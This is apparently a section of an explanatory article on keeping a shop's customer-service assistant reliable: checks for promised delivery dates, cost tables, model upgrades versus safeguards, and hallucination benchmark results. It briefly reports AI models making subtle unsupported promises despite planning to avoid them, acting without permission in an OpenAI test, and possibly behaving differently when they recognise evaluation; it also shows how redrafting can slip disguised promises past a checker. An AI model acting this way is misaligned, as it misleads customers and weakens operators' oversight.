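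The model that checks will also make mistakes, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* warns that the models used to detect errors may make errors themselves. When OpenAI asked people to assess claims that its automatic grader had extracted from ChatGPT answers, they agreed with the grader's verdict 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. That supports using the grader to compare models, but a live check with the same rate of disagreement would need testing before the shop let it block replies.

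A weak check can do more harm than good. In the FACTS test, the GPT-5 judge missed 32% of ungrounded replies and wrongly failed 27% of grounded ones. If the shop's check had the same error rates and 5 of every 100 drafts contained an unsupported claim, it would catch 3 or 4 of those 5 but also flag about 26 good drafts.

Without the check, the five bad replies would cost $100. With the check, the bad replies it missed would cost about $32 and having employees answer all the flagged messages would cost about $147, a total of $179. The shop's replies and documents are much shorter than those in FACTS, so its check would probably do better, but the shop has to measure that.

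Removing the flagged sentence often takes less work than handing over the whole message. If the assistant adds that the shop will email a prepaid label, a program can delete that sentence and send the rest. It must not delete a condition such as "if the coat is unworn", because the shop would be promising too much.

Adding a second checker helps less if both miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 20 of 100 unsupported claims. If their mistakes were independent, about 4 claims would pass both. But suppose both miss the same 10, perhaps because they misread an ambiguous policy in the same way, and each misses another 10 at random from the other 90. Then about 11 would pass both.

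Using a different company's model may reduce this overlap, though models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes. Giving the checker evidence that the writer didn't have helps more. In OpenAI's tests without search, the model answered from memory, but the o3 grader could look up the claims. The shop can likewise give the checker the full tracking record, even if the draft used only a summary. But a checker that relies on the returns page won't detect that the page is out of date.

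### Catching promises

The draft can pass every factual check and still promise a date. The simplest promise check is a pattern, a short program that searches the text for listed words and arrangements of characters. The shop's pattern could look for:

- the names of weekdays, and words such as "today", "tomorrow" and "weekend"
- dates such as "12 December" and "12/12"
- a number followed by "hours", "days" or "weeks".

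Month names should count only beside a number. Otherwise the pattern will treat "You may return it" as a reference to May.

The pattern can't identify what a date refers to, and it misses promises that contain none of the listed terms. To handle these cases, the shop needs a classifier, a model that reads the draft and decides whether it makes a promise. The classifier should also receive the customer's question, since even a bare "Yes" can be a promise. The shop could instruct it to check whether a reasonable customer would expect the parcel by a particular time after reading the draft, and could include the borderline examples from the shop's marking guide in the instruction.

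The two methods might handle these drafts as follows.

| Draft | Pattern | Classifier | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It will arrive on Friday" | Flags it | Flags it | Block |
| "Yes, you'll have it for the party" | Misses it | Flags it | Block |
| "There's no need to buy a backup present" | Misses it | Misses it | Block |
| "It left the depot on Wednesday" | Flags it | Passes it | Send |
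| "You can return it within 30 days" | Flags it | Passes it | Send |
| "We can't say whether it will come by Saturday" | Flags it | Flags it | Send |

To choose between the methods, the shop has to count how many drafts each one catches, misses and wrongly blocks. Suppose employees mark 1,000 drafts and find that 60 make a promise. Of these, 42 contain a day, date or period and 18 don't. Among the 940 allowed drafts, 240 mention a date or period for another reason.

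A missed promise costs $20, and passing a draft to an employee costs $5. Sending the fixed reply instead costs $1 on average, because some customers write back. The last two columns add the cost of the missed promises to the cost of replacing every blocked draft.

| Check | Promises caught | Promises missed | Allowed drafts blocked | Total cost if employees reply | Total cost with a fixed reply |
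|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 0 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Pattern | 42 | 18 | 240 | $1,770 | $642 |
| Classifier | 52 | 8 | 19 | $515 | $231 |
| Block if either flags | 54 | 6 | 247 | $1,625 | $421 |
| Block only if both flag | 40 | 20 | 12 | $660 | $452 |

If employees answer the blocked messages, using the pattern alone costs more than having no check. Acting on a flag costs $5 and saves $20 if the draft contains a promise, so it saves money only when more than a quarter of the flagged drafts contain one. The share is 15% for the pattern (42 of 282) and 73% for the classifier (52 of 71). With a fixed reply instead, the required share falls to 5%, so even the pattern is worth using.

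The shop can make the pattern more useful by stopping the model from writing dates. Where the reply needs the dispatch date, the model writes a marker, and a program later replaces it with the date from the tracking record. The return period can come from the policy page in the same way. The pattern runs before these replacements, so almost any date it finds is one the model added itself. If this reduced the wrongly blocked drafts from 240 to 20, the pattern alone would cost $670 with employees answering, instead of $1,770.

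A classifier that pays for itself with one model may not with another. If a different model made only 6 promises in 1,000 drafts, the same classifier would catch about 5 and wrongly block about 20. Sending all 25 drafts to employees would cost $125 and prevent only $100 of harm. Using the fixed reply instead would cost $25, so it would still be worthwhile.

These estimates also depend on having enough marked examples. Catching 52 promises out of 60 gives an estimated rate of 87%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 93%. The marked set should include indirect promises about as often as they occur in practice, because the classifier will look better than it is if nearly all the examples name a weekday.

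Some promises concern the assistant's own future actions. "I'll watch your parcel and message you if it's delayed" contains no date, but it is false unless the system can do this. OpenAI tests its models for unsupported promises of future work and found that GPT-5.6 Sol made them much less often than GPT-5.5. In the few remaining cases, Sol's reasoning often included a plan to avoid such a promise, but its answer then contained a subtle one. The classifier should therefore always check the reply the customer will receive. The shop can add this kind of promise to the same instruction at almost no extra cost.

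### Sending, replacing or handing over

In the draft for this customer, the explanation of the returns policy passes both checks, but the classifier flags the last sentence, "It should be there in time for Saturday". The system can keep the returns explanation and replace the flagged sentence with the shop's fixed text, which gives the latest tracking status, the time of the last scan and the tracking link, and says that the shop can't confirm a delivery day.

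Asking the model to rewrite a blocked draft often works, but repeating this until a draft passes gives the model more chances to produce a promise that the checker misses. Suppose a question leads to an obvious promise in 60% of drafts, a disguised one in 10% and an acceptable answer in 30%. The checker blocks all the obvious promises and misses all the disguised ones. If the shop sends the fixed reply after the first block, 10% of customers receive a promise. If it keeps requesting drafts until one passes, 25% do, because 10 of every 40 drafts that pass contain a disguised promise. The system should therefore allow one rewrite at most, or none for questions that often lead to promises.

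The fixed reply may not help the customer decide whether to buy another present, and it is useless if she has already read the tracking page. If she asks again, or the tracking record hasn't changed for several days, the system should pass her to an employee instead of repeating the text. The shop should count how many customers write back after the fixed reply, because a high number means the $1 in the calculation is too low.

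When the system hands a conversation to an employee, it should include the tracking record, the draft with the flagged sentence marked, and the reason for the block. An employee who receives only the draft may send it to the customer unchanged, including the blocked promise.

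## Choosing between a newer model and a better system

In this invented example, customers send the shop's assistant 10,000 delivery questions a month. The current model promises a date in 4% of its answers, and a newer model in 1%. The shop could also add an output check that catches 90% of promises before customers see them. The table shows how many promises would reach customers each month.

| | Without the check | With the check |
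|---|---|---|
| Present model | 400 | 40 |
| Newer model | 100 | 10 |

If the shop can make only one change, adding the check prevents more promises than switching to the newer model. The newer model alone removes 75% of the promises, so a check that caught fewer than that would do worse.

The order of the changes affects how much each one appears to achieve. The newer model prevents 300 promises a month if the shop has no check, but only 30 if it already has one. A supplier who quotes the 300 figure to a shop with a working check overstates the benefit tenfold.

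### When the two changes interact

The figure of 10 assumes that the check also catches 90% of the newer model's promises. The newer model may no longer write "It will arrive on Friday" but still write "There's no need to buy a backup present", which is harder to detect. If the check catches only 60% of the newer model's promises, 40 still reach customers, and upgrading doesn't improve the shop's compliance with this rule.

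Let a be the number of errors with neither change, b with only the newer model, c with only the new system, and d with both. If each change removes the same share of errors whether or not the other is in place, then

d = b × c / a

In the first example, the prediction is 100 × 40 / 400 = 10. If the measured d is well above the prediction, the two changes prevent many of the same errors, and if it is well below, each change makes the other more effective.

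| Neither change | Newer model only | New system only | Both | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 40 | 10 | Make both if the last 30 errors justify the cost |
| 400 | 100 | 40 | 40 | Change the system, and upgrade only for other reasons |
| 400 | 380 | 390 | 50 | Make both changes together |
| 400 | 100 | 40 | 150 | Find out why they clash before combining them |

The third row could arise if a new tracking tool returned the courier's raw codes. The current model would misread them, and the newer model could read them but wouldn't receive them in the old system, so a shop that tried the tool and the newer model separately would reject both.

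Switching to a newer model and improving the system can conflict if the new system includes a prompt written for the present model. In Choi and colleagues' tests, adding examples to the prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 refuse more disguised requests and Gemma 3 27B refuse fewer.

### What wrongly blocked answers cost

Suppose the check also blocks 2% of the answers that contain no promise. As before, a promise that reaches a customer costs $20, an employee's reply costs $5 and a fixed reply costs $1.

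| | Promises sent | Allowed answers blocked | Monthly cost if employees reply | Monthly cost with a fixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model, no check | 400 | 0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Newer model, no check | 100 | 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Present model with check | 40 | 192 | $3,560 | $1,352 |
| Newer model with check | 10 | 198 | $1,640 | $488 |

If employees answer the blocked messages, the newer model alone is cheaper than the present model with the check, even though it sends more promises. If a fixed reply is used instead, the present model with the check is cheaper. Neither ranking would change if the newer model cost an extra cent per answer, which would add $100 a month.

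A check also has to be more accurate to be worth using with a better model. If employees reply, the check saves money as long as it wrongly blocks less than about 11% of allowed answers with the present model, or less than 2.7% with the newer one.

### Search and newer models in HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on difficult questions with and without web search. The test has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Many of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools. After each of the first two answers, another model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, so every conversation contains three answers. The tested model's prompt includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

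A judging system extracts the claims, searches the web and opens the cited sources, including PDFs. It checks whether each source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, one answer cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the test was designed to use questions whose answers should not change.

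Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge instead checks for packages that don't exist and for functions or settings that a real package lacks. An answer fails if it contains even one of these errors.

To limit costs, the researchers used 100 conversations in each of the first three fields and checked up to five claims per answer. They used all 200 programming conversations. The table gives hallucination rates for some of the models, as a share of answers in programming and of claims in the other fields.

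| Model | Average | Programming | Medicine | Research | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 71.8% | 50.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5, reasoning on | 64.8% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 58.8% | 36.8% | 72.7% | 79.4% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 53.8% | 32.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on, with search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% |
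| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 37.2% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 62.5% | 95.7% | 92.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning on | 80.1% | 61.8% | 95.0% | 93.5% | 70.0% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, from 60% to 30%, and cut GPT-5.2's by 29%. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2's rate was 17% lower than that of GPT-5, released four months earlier. The researchers didn't test GPT-5 with search, but it would probably have done better than GPT-5.2 without search, because search would only have had to cut its rate by more than 17%.

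The results behind these averages differ widely between fields. Search made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on law and Opus 4.5 slightly worse on programming, although both differences are small enough to be chance. On law, GPT-5.2's reasoning setting mattered more than either a newer model or search. Its hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and 28.8% at low effort, then rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate barely changed with effort.

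Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at making models report real ones accurately. In the research field, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% with search, and the share with unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. Under the judge's instructions for law, a claim with a faulty reference also counts as having unsupported content. If the research judge followed the same rule, the share of claims that misreported a real source barely changed for GPT-5.2, from 45.7% to 45.2%, but fell from 45.3% to 22.5% for Opus 4.5.

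Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 also retrieved more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedias. The shop's policy pages are short and the assistant receives their text directly, so it should misreport them less often.

In the three fields with citations, models hallucinated more in later answers, partly because they repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers to research questions reappeared later. A check that stops an error in the first answer could therefore prevent later errors too. Programming errors became less common, probably because the questions got narrower as the conversation went on.

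On a separate set of 350 short questions, models declined more often when a painting or paper was made up than when it was real but obscure. The shop's abstention test should include real but little-known kettles as well as invented ones, or it will make the newer model look too good.

The judge is a possible source of error. It agreed with two human markers on whether a source supported a claim in 87.9% of cases, but they checked only ten answers, all about research. It may also confirm claims more readily when a model with search supplies a working link. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole 30-point drop for Opus 4.5. The models tested are a year old. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* notes that the team publishes results on a project page, where a buyer can check for current models.

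### Where the newer model helped more than search

OpenAI did test both o3 and its replacement, GPT-5, with and without search. GPT-5 without search did better than o3 with search on all three sets of prompts. On biographies, for example, OpenAI found that 3.7% of GPT-5's claims were wrong without search, compared with 5.7% of o3's with search.

Since o3's error rate without search was 24.2%, the formula gives a rate of 3.7 × 5.7 / 24.2, or about 0.9%, for GPT-5 with search, close to the 1.0% that OpenAI measured. On the LongFact prompts, the prediction is also within 0.2 percentage points of the measured rate. The two changes therefore hardly interacted, even though search prevented errors in 18.5% of o3's claims and only 2.7% of GPT-5's.

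The newer model also did better when both models could search. On prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found at least one major error in 22.0% of o3's responses and 4.8% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 made nearly as many correct claims per response (7.2, compared with 7.7 for o3), so it did not reduce errors mainly by leaving things out.

These results and HalluHard's differ largely because of the questions. As Fan and colleagues point out, tests such as LongFact cover subjects that are thoroughly documented on the web, so a model can learn much of the material in training. Their own questions often depend on details that appear in only one document. Academic citations are similar, and GPT-5 still got many of them wrong without internet access, although Human Progress reports that it made half as many errors as GPT-4o.

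Some model upgrades also help much more than others. On OpenAI's later ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5 with search made fewer major errors than GPT-5.2 without it, so turning on search would have helped a GPT-5 user more than upgrading without it.

There is less evidence from systems like the shop's. In Hintsanen's small study, GPT-3.5-turbo with a one-sentence instruction to abstain hallucinated on 6% of questions, compared with 30% for the newer GPT-4o without it. Tau-bench, a customer-service test, gives every model the same tools and policy, so its scores don't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the system around it.

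*Mind2Web 2* (2025) instead compares complete web-research systems. OpenAI's Deep Research hallucinated on 23% of tasks, and each of the other systems did so on at least half. The systems use different models, search methods and instructions, so a buyer can use these results to choose a system but not to work out which part of it to improve.

### How many test questions the shop needs

Even if the newer model answers 300 different delivery questions without promising a date, it could still promise one in around 1% of answers. If the cases are independent, a model with a 1% rate has about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no promises in the test. Roughly one shop in 20 that tested such a model would see no promises, then get about 100 a month from 10,000 questions. To rule out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence, the shop would need about 3,000 answers without a promised date.

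The questions should be independent because a model that fails one tends to fail similar ones. If 100 of the 300 questions are versions of "Will it come on Friday?", a model that handles one correctly will probably handle the rest correctly too, and the set could miss other kinds of breach. The questions also have to resemble those that customers ask. OpenAI added a similar warning to its GPT-6 Astra system card on 9 September, saying that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

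The shop needs about 425 questions per model for an 80% chance of clearly distinguishing a 4% rate from a 1% rate. With the check in place, the rates fall to 0.4% and 0.1%, and the same chance takes about 4,350 questions per model. The shop can use fewer questions by measuring how often each model's drafts contain a promise, then how many of those promises the check catches. The second measurement needs promises written by the newer model, since the present model's may be easier to detect.

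The newer model makes a promise in one of every 100 drafts, so collecting 60 promises from ordinary questions would take about 6,000 drafts. The shop can collect them faster by asking questions that tend to provoke promises, as long as it doesn't use those questions to estimate the overall breach rate.

### Carrying out an upgrade

The shop should first write down the exact model version, effort setting, system prompt, documents and tools for both trials. Launch scores can come from different settings. According to a note in OpenAI's announcement of Astra, quoted by Fortune, its scores are the highest at any effort setting, so a shop that pays for low effort may get worse results. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that Astra's system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran the tests.

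The shop then runs all three private test sets on both models:

1. The abstention set compares wrong answers and unneeded abstentions.
2. The document set compares unsupported claims in each of the cases where documents answer the question, lack the answer, disagree or contradict what the model learned in training.
3. The rule set compares breaches and needless refusals, including in long conversations and with insistent customers.

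The same person or program should grade both models' replies without knowing which model wrote them. Before anyone sees the results, the shop should set separate limits for each kind of error. It might require fewer breaches and allow needless refusals to rise by no more than two percentage points. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* makes a comparison of this kind, and reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is better at avoiding refusals of harmless ones. The comparison used general safety requests, so it doesn't predict how Astra will apply a shop's rule.

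Both models answer the same questions, so the shop should look at the questions that only one model fails. Suppose the newer model obeys the rule on 14 questions where the present one breaks it, and breaks it on 4 where the present one obeys. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. An employee should still read the 4 new failures. If all of them involve parcels sent as gifts, the shop has found a specific fault that it would have missed by comparing only the totals.

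If the newer model passes, the shop can give it to a random 5% of customers and keep each customer with one model for the whole conversation. At 10,000 delivery questions a month, that gives about 500 drafts to read. A model with a 1% breach rate would make promises in about 5 of them, and one with a 4% rate in about 20. The shop could return to the old model if it finds more than 10 such drafts. This limit would wrongly stop the better model about 1% of the time and would catch a model no better than the old one about 99% of the time.

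Employees should count promises in the drafts, before the output check removes them. Otherwise the shop could mistake a good check for a good model, or fail to notice that the check is removing many more promises than before. They should also count customers who write back or ask for a person, because a model can follow every rule and still be unhelpful. If the results hold, the shop can expand to 25% of customers and then to all of them. It should keep the old settings so that it can switch back.

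### Whether better models will replace safeguards

HalluHard's results show that language models released in 2025 still hallucinate. This contradicts a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported by The Decoder, that language models no longer do so. More careful optimists could argue that models are improving fast enough for operators to remove most of the checks around them.

OpenAI's comparison of o3 and GPT-5 supports this, since the upgrade did more than adding search. A test that OpenAI built after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face also supports it. The test gives models difficult or impossible tasks and measures whether they act on targets without permission. Without the safeguards intended for OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol acted without permission in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Few output checks could match that improvement, and a check would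 also block some legitimate work.

The test covers actions, not promises to customers, and OpenAI designed it around a known failure. In its 9 September note, OpenAI advises readers to consider such results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and its findings on evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested). A model that recognises a test may behave differently with customers.

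The strongest argument for putting system design first is that some facts change after a model is trained. Even a perfect model needs the tracking record to give a parcel's location this morning, and the current policy to answer a question about returns if the shop changed its rules yesterday. A better model may detect that this information is missing, and it will probably read it more accurately when the system supplies it, but it can't answer correctly without it.

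The choice is less clear for fixed rules. A model's training won't include this shop's rule against giving delivery dates, but a good model can read the rule and nearly always follow it. A program that sends fixed tracking text doesn't rely on the model to follow the rule, so it works the same way after every upgrade. This is useful because newer models are sometimes worse. For example, Fable 5.1 guessed more than Fable 5, and GPT-5.1 kept less closely to documents than GPT-5.

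The two views therefore apply to different safeguards. Repeated drafts, long lists of reminders and checks for unsupported claims make up for a model's weaknesses, and the shop may be able to drop them as models improve. Tracking tools and current policy pages supply information that no model has, so the shop will still need them.

The promise check is of the first kind, and the shop can tell from its logs when to remove it. Suppose only 0.1% of a later model's answers promise a date, or 10 a month. The check would catch 9 of them, saving $180 at $20 per broken promise, but it would also block about 200 good answers. Even if a fixed reply costing $1 replaced each blocked answer, the 209 replies would cost $209, so the shop would save money by switching the check off. If each broken promise cost $500, because the shop sold wedding dresses, the check would save $4,500 a month and should stay.
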